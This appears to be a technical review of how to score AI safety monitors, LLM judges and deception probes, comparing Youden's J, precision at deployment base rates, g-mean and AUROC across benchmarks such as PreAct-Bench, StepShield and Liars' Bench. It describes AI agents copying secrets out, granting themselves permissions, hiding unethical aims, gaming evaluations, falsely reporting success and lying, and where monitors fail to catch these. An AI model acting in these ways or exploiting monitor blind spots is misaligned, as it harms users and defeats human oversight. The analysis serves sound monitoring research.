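Monitor A has the higher J but needs about 27 times as many actions. Nearly everything it flags is a false alarm, and chance variation in the number of false alarms obscures the small difference between the models. Even these samples are modest, because the expected gap is only two standard errors and about half of such comparisons would show a smaller one. By the same calculation, Monitor A is the better choice only when the models' rates are above about 21%.

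The Meta judges are much closer, with ratios of 1.55 for the stricter judge and 1.53 for the lenient one at a violation rate of 8.3%. Below about 7%, the lenient judge separates models better. In the format case, the judge with the lower J already has the higher ratio, 1.02 against 0.88, so the judge that Collot and colleagues select would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference.

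As the true rate approaches zero, y approaches FPR, so detectors rank by J / √(FPR × (1 − FPR)). This ranking gives false alarms much more weight than J does, but less than precision does. Precision would be a poor replacement for J here. A monitor that catches 1% of harmful actions and never raises a false alarm has perfect precision, but the comparison above would require about 1.2 million actions per model with it, slightly more than with Monitor A.

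Collot and colleagues' simulation already includes sampling noise, and balanced accuracy still wins on average under the conditions they simulated. But the simulation draws violation rates evenly from 1% to 50%, which puts two models about 16 percentage points apart on average. It also draws false-positive rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one judge in a hundred has a rate below 1%. Half of the simulated judges flag acceptable responses more often than violations. No developer would consider such a judge, so some of the advantage of balanced accuracy may come from avoiding them. The test with very rare positives doesn't settle the matter either, because it changed the golden set and not the models' violation rates.

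Pinterest's practice suggests that avoiding false alarms matters more than recall when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a language model to label a sample of content and estimate the daily share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. At a true rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest therefore tunes the labelling prompt to make FPR as low as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. A developer who maximised J would accept an extra percentage point of FPR in exchange for slightly more than one point of recall, which would ruin the measurement at this violation rate. However, Pinterest needs to know the level of the rate as well as its changes, which is harder than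 ranking two models.

### Correcting the measured rate

Since the judge distorts the true rate in a known way, a developer can reverse the distortion:

x = (y − FPR) / J

For the Meta model that the stricter judge scored at 20.6%, this gives (0.206 − 0.145) / 0.614, or 10%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in TPR and FPR as well as in y.

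Their variance formula has J² in the denominator, so halving J quadruples the variance, all else equal. A low J is therefore also a warning that a corrected rate may be unreliable. But FPR matters just as much when violations are rare. Suppose a developer tests Monitor A on 1,000 harmless actions and estimates its FPR at 10%. The 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, which becomes 2.3 points in the corrected rate after division by J. That is too wide to detect a true violation rate of 0.1%. Reducing the corrected rate's margin to 0.05 points would require about 2.2 million labelled harmless actions for Monitor A and about 43,000 for Monitor B.

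If people have to label that many items anyway, they might do better to measure the violation rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a lower-variance estimate than the same number of human labels alone. At a violation rate of 1%, a judge with equal TPR and specificity and an unlimited supply of responses to grade needs both to be slightly above 99%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

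*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The method converts a limit of α on the true rate into a limit of FPR + J × α on the measured rate, then tightens the second limit to allow for errors in the estimated TPR and FPR. This test is more powerful than a test on a small human-labelled sample only if the judge has a high enough TPR and a low enough FPR.

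Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. People label a random sample of the model's responses, the judge grades the same sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the violation rate it measured on the full set. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different violation rate from the full set. The Rogan–Gladen formula stays valid as long as TPR and FPR are the same in both, so a developer can deliberately fill the labelled set with violations. This is an advantage when violations are rare, because a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about one violation at a rate of 0.1%.

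Both the slope argument and the formula assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, one judge (Mistral Large) had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The results with this judge were as follows:

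| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (a tuned version) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the wrong estimate worse, and its interval excluded the true value. Only prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but it overestimated the lead. Fiedler agrees with Collot and colleagues that J is the right score for selecting judges, but recommends also reporting J separately for each model and the difference between the two values. Even these figures may not reveal a problem with the shared correction. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ clearly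 between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

Developers often have to assume that error rates measured on one dataset hold on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs was between two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the rates apply to such pairs.

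*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that had a recall of only about 0.2 and flagged nothing on part of the data. A measured rate of zero from such a judge can be informative about the true rate, but only if people have checked how much the judge misses. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that a scanner that catches half of all violations can rule out a rate of 5% or more if it finds none in about 120 transcripts. By the same reasoning, a scanner that catches a fifth would need about 300. However, estimating the catch rate requires labelled violations, and Mohl and colleagues found so few in their development transcripts that they created artificial ones.

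### The g-mean and the monitoring of reasoning

A separate argument for ignoring the base rate comes from research on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Guan and colleagues proposed the g-mean for measuring this in 2025, and *CoT monitorability*, a February 2026 blog post by Yong, explains why it is better than F1. How visible a model's misbehaviour is and how often it misbehaves are different properties, so a score for the first should not depend on the second.

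Yong imagines five models whose reasoning is equally transparent, so that the monitor has a TPR and a specificity of 99% on each. They misbehave at rates from 90% down to 1%. The g-mean is 0.99 for all five, but F1 falls from 0.99 for the worst-behaved model to 0.66 for the best-behaved, so a reader might conclude that the safest model is the hardest to monitor. Yong mistakenly gives the lower F1 as 0.33, which is the result of leaving out the factor of 2 in the post's own formula. The fall in F1 is therefore smaller than Yong reports, but the argument still holds.

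F1 can also give a useless monitor a high score. If a model misbehaves 99.9% of the time, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.999, but its g-mean and J are zero.

This is convincing for questions about the models, but someone who has to read the alarms needs to know how many of them are false. When the best-behaved of Yong's models misbehaves 1% of the time, half of the alarms it sets off are false, and the g-mean of 0.99 doesn't show this.

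Yong also points out that the g-mean can hide the balance between the two kinds of error. A monitor with a TPR of 0.64 and a specificity of 1.0 has the same g-mean, 0.8, as one with 0.8 on both. Yong is concerned that the first monitor misses 36% of the misbehaviour, but at a low base rate the monitors differ more strikingly in their false alarms. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, every alarm from the first monitor is real, compared with about 0.4% of alarms from the second.

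*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether a monitor notices that a nudge has changed a model's behaviour, and compared explicit nudges with implicit ones. In one setting, the monitor's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher for explicit nudges, but the squared g-mean was almost the same (0.496 compared with 0.486) because specificity was lower. In another setting, explicit nudges changed the model's behaviour about 99% of the time, which left only 15 cases with a nudge and no change. The g-mean doesn't depend on the base rate, but an estimate of it can still rest on very few cases when one class is rare.

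*Value Leakage* (2026) also reports the components of a squared g-mean separately. True-negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so differences in the score came almost entirely from differences in the estimated catch rate. Readers could not have learned this from the combined score alone.

### Reporting both error rates

An alternative to these scores is to report TPR and FPR separately. Collot and colleagues object that two separate rates often don't show which system is better. But they also advise developers to inspect both rates, and they accept that a safety team may want very high recall even if it lowers balanced accuracy.

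*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, answers that give in to a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation. A monitor that reacts only to a suspicious-looking task will flag both responses, so each catch is offset by a false alarm. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and reported the miss rate (1 − TPR) and the false-alarm rate separately. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), but many models were worse than some other model on both rates.

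They also varied the instructions. The next table gives results for four older models, which were asked for either a verdict alone or a verdict with quoted evidence. J is calculated from the two rates.

| Monitor | Verdict only: misses / false alarms | J | With evidence: misses / false alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 0.32 | 25% / 50% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 0.42 | 13% / 53% | 0.34 |
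| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 0.49 | 7% / 58% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 0.31 | 20% / 36% | 0.44 |

Asking for evidence lowered J for three of the four monitors, including Gemini. Gemini's misses fell by half while its false alarms rose by more than half, and that trade-off might suit a first filter whose alarms go to a better monitor. A developer who saw only J would miss this and conclude that the instruction made all three monitors worse. Both rates improved for Qwen3-14B, so the instruction helped it for any purpose. When Yang and colleagues instead put labelled examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini had the same J, 0.43. DeepSeek missed 22% of the misbehaviour and raised false alarms on 35% of the benign responses, while Gemini missed 11% and raised false alarms on 46%.

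Reporting only one of the rates would be worse than reporting Youden's J, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of answers that give in to misleading hints. The model then missed little in almost every category of misbehaviour, including those it had not trained on, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses.

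The two rates also give a monitor's precision at other base rates. Half of the responses in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are misbehaviour. If only 0.1% were misbehaviour and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 420 of Gemini's verdict-only alarms would be real, even though it has the highest J in the table, 0.49.

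## The case for precision at the base rate expected in deployment

Someone who had to respond to 420 alarms from Gemini to find one real case would probably not call it the best monitor, however high its J. An alarm may wake an engineer, stop an agent halfway through a job or suspend a customer's account, and a false alarm causes this disruption without catching any harm. On this view, developers should score a detector by its precision at the base rate expected in deployment.

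The argument is strongest when reviewers can't read every alarm. Suppose a team watches the million actions of the earlier example, 1,000 of them harmful, and has time to check 1,000 alarms. Monitor A raises 100,800 alarms and Monitor B raises 1,599. If the team picks alarms at random, it finds about nine harmful actions with A and about 375 with B. A flags more of the harmful actions, but the number the team finds is the number of alarms it checks multiplied by precision. (If the monitor also gives scores, the team can start with the most suspicious alarms, which amounts to raising the threshold.)

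Low precision can also make reviewers careless, and a high catch rate in a test is of little use if reviewers don't believe the alarms. Axelsson repeats old advice from physical security that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to ignore a real one.

Axelsson also wanted the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. At low base rates it nearly always does, even with a monitor that never fires, so this criterion doesn't help a developer choose a detector. The developer has to look at precision and the catch rate.

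### Computing precision at a chosen base rate

Precision@π is the precision a detector would have if a share π of items were harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, computes it with Bayes' rule, taking TPR and FPR from a balanced test and π from the base rate expected in use. Its worked example is a detector with a TPR and a specificity of 90%, the same as Monitor A. If 8 of 100 requests are malicious, the detector catches about 7 of them and flags about 9 of the 92 harmless ones, so only 44% of its alarms are correct, compared with 90% on a balanced test.

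If a publication gives only the precision on a balanced test, the odds form of Bayes' rule is enough to convert it to another base rate. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. At a base rate of 8%, multiplying by the prior odds of 8/92 gives about 1.65 to 1, or a precision of 62%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1/999 and the precision falls to 1.9%.

A detector's F1 on a balanced test does not determine its precision at the base rate expected in deployment. A detector with an F1 of 0.90 on such a test might catch 82% of harmful items and raise no false alarms, or catch all of them and flag 22% of harmless items. At a base rate of 8%, its precision would be 100% in the first case and 28% in the second.

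Detectors rank in the same order by precision at every base rate, so a balanced test is enough to rank them. Precision@π also gives the fraction of alarms that would be correct at the base rate expected in deployment, which determines whether the alarms are usable.

### Predicting how a plan will end

The harmful plans in *PreAct-Bench* still look innocent when the monitor judges them. For each task, GPT-5-mini wrote an honest plan and one with a hidden unethical aim. The tasks come from academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict whether the plan will become unethical. In one example, a professor draws up a grading rubric, trains the teaching assistants to use it and sets up a final review of all grades. In the steps that the monitor doesn't see, the professor uses that review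 to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models recognised that this plan would become unethical.

*PreAct-Bench* uses a balanced test with F1 as the main score. It also reports miss rates and precision at a base rate of 8%. The next table shows five of the monitors, all older models.

| Monitor | F1 on balanced data | Misses | False alarms | Youden's J | Precision@8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
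| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 0.72 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 0% | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.8% | 0.72 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 31.8% | 7.4% | 0.61 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.627 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The F1 scores are averages over the five domains, while the miss rates and precisions pool all the trajectories (sequences of steps). The false-alarm rates and J are calculated from the published miss rates and precisions. *PreAct-Bench* gives the same figures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning overall as for politics alone, so the last row instead combines the model's results for the separate domains.

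Gemma3-27B beats GPT-5.4 on F1 and on J, but at a base rate of 8% about two thirds of its alarms are false, and none of GPT-5.4's are. In 1,000 trajectories, 80 of them harmful, Gemma would catch 69 and raise about 128 false alarms. GPT-5.4 would catch 55 and raise none. So a developer who chose Gemma would gain about 14 catches at the price of 128 false alarms. (Gemma's published F1 for daily life, 0.710, doesn't match its error rates there, which imply about 0.82. The higher figure would widen its lead on F1.)

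Gemma and Qwen3-30B-A3B have practically equal values of J, but Gemma flagged about 145 harmless trajectories and Qwen about 8.

This is better evidence against scoring at a base rate of 50% than against F1 itself. If the developer recalculates F1 at a base rate of 8%, GPT-5.4 comes first, scoring 0.82 to Gemma's 0.50.

The base rate also affects one of the main findings of *PreAct-Bench*, that letting a model reason before it answers makes it a worse monitor. Reasoning lowers F1 for both sizes of Qwen3 in the table. But at a base rate of 8%, it raises the 8-billion-parameter model's precision from 0.445 to about 0.85, because it nearly eliminates false alarms. It also raises that model's miss rate from about a third to a half, so whether the model should reason depends on what the developer does with an alarm. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no such trade-off, because reasoning nearly doubles its misses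 and slightly lowers its precision.

### The F1 of a detector that flags everything

The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, has an F1 of 0.667 in every domain. This is exactly what a detector earns on balanced data by flagging everything. Such a detector has a TPR of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which is two thirds at a base rate of 50%. GPT-4o averages only 0.613, so F1 ranks it below a detector that carries no information at all. Yet GPT-4o raised no false alarms in four of the five domains. Its weakness is that it missed 62% of the harmful trajectories. (*PreAct-Bench* also lists error rates for a "qwen3-0.6b" that don't fit an F1 of 0.667, so the score doesn't prove that this model flagged everything.)

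Gemma3-4B, a clearer case, also has an average F1 of 0.667. In three domains it missed nothing and had a precision of 0.080 at a base rate of 8%. It must have flagged nearly every trajectory in those domains, so its alarms were no more informative than picking trajectories at random.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this problem is not limited to balanced data. Suppose a detector knows nothing and flags c of N items at random. It can expect to catch πc harmful items, so its expected F1 is

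2πc / (πN + c)

This rises with c at any base rate, so flagging all N items maximizes it. A developer who tunes a useless monitor's threshold on F1 will therefore end up with a monitor that flags everything. The resulting F1 is visibly poor at low base rates (0.15 at 8% and 0.002 at 0.1%), but on balanced data it is 0.67, which looks respectable.

Lipton and colleagues also show that if an informative detector outputs accurate probabilities, F1 is highest when the threshold is half of the best F1 the detector can reach. To maximize F1, a monitor whose best F1 is 0.2 should flag every action with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, although nine in ten alarms near that threshold would be false. The threshold therefore depends on how hard the detection problem is, and not on how much harm a false alarm does.

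None of this counts against J, which is zero for a detector that flags everything.

### Monitors for rogue coding agents

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision in the same way for detectors of coding agents that go beyond their task, for example by copying secrets to an outside server or granting themselves extra permissions. Its held-out test contains 108 runs in which the agent does this and 108 clean runs on matching tasks. Language models wrote these runs from incident patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the detectors.

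One detector searches each step for 847 text patterns associated with attacks. Another checks 23 kinds of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a permitted folder. The main judge is GPT-4.1-mini, which reads each step in context. A hybrid uses the patterns first and sends the uncertain steps to the judge. Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini as the judge.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | F1 on balanced data | Precision@8.1% | Precision@0.1% |
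|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.95 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.93 | 89% | 9% |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.69 | 13% | 0.2% |
| Pattern matcher | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.65 | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Rule checker | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.32 | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Felicia and colleagues give the precision at 8.1% for the main judge and the pattern matcher. The other precisions and the F1 for o4-mini follow from the error rates.

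At a base rate of 8.1%, about 91% of the pattern matcher's alarms are false, despite its recall of 86%. Picking the same number of runs at random would find nearly as many rogue ones. Its F1 of 0.65 is slightly below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every run. The rule checker is worse than random, because it flags clean runs slightly more often than rogue ones.

At a base rate of 8.1%, three in five of the main judge's alarms are real, but at 0.1% it would raise about 58 false alarms for each real one. Its false-positive rate is estimated from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. Even if the true rate were 2.6%, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real at a base rate of 0.1%.

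The ranking of the two judges also reverses: GPT-4.1-mini has higher F1 and J, but o4-mini has much higher precision. One would expect this from a judge that flags only when it is confident, although o4-mini's false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm.

These precisions are generous because an alarm counts as real if the agent goes rogue at any point in the run, even if that happens well after the alarm. On average, the pattern matcher fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, when a reviewer would have found nothing. Felicia and colleagues report that only 23% of its detections came at the first rogue step or in the three steps after it, compared with 89% for the main judge. Counting only those alarms as real lowers precision at the 8.1% base rate to about 2% for the pattern matcher and 53% for the judge.

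Precision@π also depends on which harmless items the developer used to measure FPR. On a larger set of paired runs, the main judge flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and caught only 62% of the rogue ones. With those figures, its precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% instead of 60%.

### Detectors that hardly ever fire

A developer who looked only at precision might choose a detector that almost never fires. Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised no false alarms in any domain of *PreAct-Bench*, so its precision was 1.000, but it missed 50% to 65% of the harmful trajectories, depending on the domain.

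Both studies report misses as well as precision, which few people would defend as the only score. *PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful trajectories and has a precision of at least 70% at the assumed base rate. No monitor in its main comparison meets both conditions. GPT-5.4 misses too many harmful trajectories, and Gemma3-27B's precision is too low. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, though, and Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeds the limit on misses by less than two percentage points.

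Alternatively, the developer can set every detector to raise the same number of alarms. If a detector flags a share q of all items, then

precision = π × TPR / q

When two detectors watch the same stream and flag the same share q of it, the one that catches more positives also has the higher precision. Fixing q prevents a detector from gaining an advantage by flagging almost nothing, and evaluators can set q to match the number of alarms that reviewers have time to read.

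*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two detectors in this way, a small classifier that takes about a millisecond per run and a language model acting as a judge. Both look for runs in which an agent fails the task but reports success. When each flags 10% of the runs, the classifier catches 72% of these failures and the judge catches 13%. Half of the classifier's alarms are real. By the formula, about 7% of the runs are such failures and about 9% of the judge's alarms are real, hardly better than the 7% expected from flagging runs at random.

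Even so, the paper recommends the classifier only for triage (choosing which runs people should review), not for acting on its own. A precision of 50% is high enough for triage but too low for automatic action. The developer needs to know the precision to decide between these uses, and neither J nor the catch rate gives it.

### No false alarms in a finite test

GPT-5.4's precision of 1.000 means that it raised no false alarms in the test, but its false-positive rate could still be above zero. The published rates imply that *PreAct-Bench* has about 240 harmless trajectories in law and contracts and about 200 in each of the other domains, or roughly 1,040 in all.

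The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the probability of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials. If the event has probability f, the chance of not seeing it is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so the upper 95% limit on the probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which they wrote as a reminder to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication.

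For GPT-5.4, the limit is 3/1,040, or about 0.29%. At a base rate of 8%, its precision would still be at least 95%, so the conclusion that its alarms are trustworthy holds. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. Even the low end is far above Gemma3-27B's precision of about 0.6% at that base rate, but a developer would not know whether most of GPT-5.4's alarms would be real or false. GPT-5.4 would have to judge about 4,300 harmless trajectories without a false alarm to show that at least half its alarms would be real.

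*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a more extreme example from medical screening, a test for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one newborn in 250,000. The test had been negative for all 13,000 babies screened before Casey, the daughter of one of the paper's authors, tested positive. Even assuming the test never misses a case, the probability that Casey had the disorder ranged from 1.7% to 100%, depending on the false-positive rate, and a range that wide is useless to a parent. The probability was 100% if the false-positive rate was zero, 4.9% if it was 1 in 13,000, and 1.7% if it was 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three limit.

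Smith and colleagues narrowed it with a Bayesian estimate. The analyst first expresses what was known about the test beforehand as if it were data, say r′ false alarms in n′ earlier trials. After r false alarms in n real trials, the estimated false-positive rate is

(r + r′) / (n + n′)

They judged one false alarm in 1,000 to be a reasonable starting estimate. After 13,000 negative results, they lowered it to 1 in 14,000. At that rate, Casey had a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. She was healthy, and her result was the test's first false positive.

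The same method works for monitors. If a developer starts by assuming one false alarm in 100 harmless items, GPT-5.4's record brings the estimated false alarm rate to 1 in 1,140, which gives a precision of about 44% at a base rate of 0.1%. But assuming ten in 1,000, which is the same rate held with more confidence, gives a precision of only about 12%. The developer gets a single number to plan with, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption until the monitor has judged many more harmless items.

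Both methods treat the harmless trajectories as independent draws from the kind of work the monitor will see in use. GPT-4o's results show why this can be misleading. It raised no false alarms in four domains but flagged 6.5% of the harmless trajectories in politics. If *PreAct-Bench* had left out politics, GPT-4o would have raised no false alarms on more than 800 harmless trajectories, and the rule of three would have put its false-positive rate below 0.4%.

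### The assumed base rate

Neither study measured the base rate it used. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from research on chatbot conversations, where it is the share of user requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The 8.1% in *StepShield* is the share of rogue runs (639 of 7,935) in a larger test set that Felicia and colleagues assembled themselves. They call it conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in ToolEmu. But benchmarks often put agents in situations designed to provoke failures, so their rates may be far above those in ordinary use.

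When most alarms are false, precision is nearly proportional to π, so an error in π causes a nearly proportional error in precision. For the main judge in *StepShield*, precision falls from 60% at a base rate of 8.1% to about 15% at 1% and 1.7% at 0.1%. Supporters of J reject precision for comparing models because it also falls when the monitored agent becomes better behaved.

Developers can avoid committing to one value of π by calculating the base rate at which half of a detector's alarms would be real. At that base rate, π / (1 − π) equals FPR / TPR.

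| Detector | Base rate at which half of the alarms are real |
|---|---|
| *StepShield*: pattern matcher | 47% |
| *PreAct-Bench*: Gemma3-27B | 14% |
| *StepShield*: judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.5% |
| *StepShield*: judge, o4-mini | 1.0% |
| *PreAct-Bench*: Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0% |
| *PreAct-Bench*: GPT-5.4 | at most about 0.4%, by the rule of three |

The developer then only has to judge whether harm is more or less common than that figure. If somewhere between 0.01% and 1% of runs are harmful, for example, most alarms from the first three detectors would be false anywhere in that range. For GPT-5.4, whether most alarms are false would depend on where in the range the true rate lies and on how many false alarms a larger test would reveal.

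## AUROC and AUPRC for deception probes

Precision at a stated base rate describes a detector at one threshold. Researchers who train a probe often have not chosen a threshold yet, so they summarise its performance across all thresholds in one number. For deception probes, which are trained to detect from a model's activations whether it is lying, researchers usually report AUROC. The main alternative is AUPRC, which many guides recommend when harmful items are rare.

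### How each area is computed

Suppose a probe scores two lies and three honest answers, and the order from most to least suspicious is lie, honest, honest, lie, honest. To draw the ROC curve, the researcher lowers the threshold past one answer at a time. Each lie moves the curve up by a half and each honest answer moves it right by a third. The area under the curve is 2/3.

Counting pairs gives the same result. The two lies and three honest answers form six pairs, each with one lie and one honest answer. The first lie outscores all three honest answers and the second outscores one, so the lie has the higher score in four of the six pairs. Machine-learning notes from EPFL describe a classifier with an AUROC of 0.5 as useless and give 1.0 as the value for perfect separation.

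To compute AUPRC, the researcher calculates precision each time the threshold passes a lie, then averages the results. Precision is 1/1 at the first lie and 2/4 at the second, so AUPRC is 0.75. If the test set contained ten copies of each honest answer, AUROC would still be 2/3, but precision at the second lie would fall to 2/22, and AUPRC to 0.55. A detector that scores items at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 at any base rate, while its AUPRC is roughly the base rate.

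AUROC is the average catch rate over all false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 100%, and AUPRC is the average precision over all catch rates from 0 to 100%. AUROC weights every percentage point of FPR equally, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01. A probe that caught nothing at any FPR below 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

### Whether the activations contain a signal

AUROC is best suited to testing whether a model's activations distinguish lies from honest answers at all. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) chose it as their main score for this reason in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies told by open-weight models in several settings. Earlier work had found that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data and tested seven types of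 probe on four of the benchmark's settings.

The next table gives AUROCs for three of the probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Each cell shows the AUROC at a layer 20% of the way through the model, followed by the AUROC at a layer 66% of the way through. The logistic probe is a linear classifier that reads the activations on the answer itself. The follow-up probe reads the activations after the researchers ask whether the last response was deceptive and fill in "No" as the model's reply. The upper-bound probe reads the same activations as the follow-up probe, but it is trained on half of the examples from the setting being tested and evaluated on the other half.

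| What the model lies about | Logistic | Follow-up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, on instruction | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

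The two right-hand columns differ only in the training data. Lies and honest answers are separable in the activations in every setting, almost perfectly in three of them, but a probe trained on other lies does not separate them. This result is useful and does not require choosing a threshold.

A score at a fixed threshold would have obscured it. Moustafa and colleagues also report recall at the default threshold of 0.5, and on the last setting the logistic probe's recall is 1% or less. From that figure alone, a reader would conclude that the probe had found nothing. An AUROC of 0.13 means something else, that an honest answer outscores a lie 87% of the time. The probe has found a strong signal with the wrong sign. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that false denials under safety pressure look, in the activations, like the opposite of ordinary fabrications. (A developer could turn the probe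 round, but only after collecting labelled lies of this kind.)

Recall can also make a probe look better than it is. On the multiple-choice questions, the logistic probe at the deeper layer has a recall of 76% but an AUROC of only 0.31. The ROC curve never falls as FPR rises, so the area under it is at least recall × (1 − FPR). With these figures, the probe must have flagged at least 58% of the honest answers.

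The other comparisons showed few consistent patterns. The deeper layer did better in some settings and worse in others, and more complex probes seldom did better than the linear one. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues compared ordinary activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of mostly inactive features. The average AUROCs differed by at most 0.04. They ran no significance tests, so small differences like these are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

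Another reason to prefer AUROC is that class balance varies widely between deception tests. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that needs no activations. The detector asks a model how likely its own answer is to be true and treats a low figure as a sign of deception. When no prompt had requested a false answer, AUROC for Qwen3-32B was 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.86 on another. On the first, 48% of responses were positive (a language model judge labelled 117 deceptive and 129 not), compared with 25% on the second. Across three models and two benchmarks, the share ranged from 13% to 61%. A detector that guessed at random would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.13 to 0.61, depending on the test, but an AUROC of about 0.5 on all of them.

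AUROCs share a scale, but the tests behind them may not be equally hard. The same probe will get a lower AUROC if the researchers include many honest answers that are hard to tell from deceptive ones. Mixing responses from different prompts can also inflate AUROC. When Asad and colleagues pooled these responses with others from prompts that did request falsehoods, most AUROCs rose, to as much as 0.99 in one dataset. They warn that a pooled AUROC partly measures which prompt produced the response.

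Asad and colleagues also trained probes on a model's activations while it judged whether a response was deceptive. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. To set a stricter baseline than 0.5, the researchers scored the same responses with 100 random directions in the activations. The top 5% of these untrained directions reached at least 0.75 on Qwen and 0.84 on another model. When the researchers applied the trained probes to activations from when the model wrote the response, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69. Random directions often scored as high, so they did not claim to have found a signal there, even though the probes scored above the 0.5 expected by chance.

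None of this requires a base rate near that of deployment, where few people would expect a model to deceive its user in half of its responses. Moustafa and colleagues accept that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, but they leave measuring catch rates under such a limit to later work.

### The part of the curve that a developer would use

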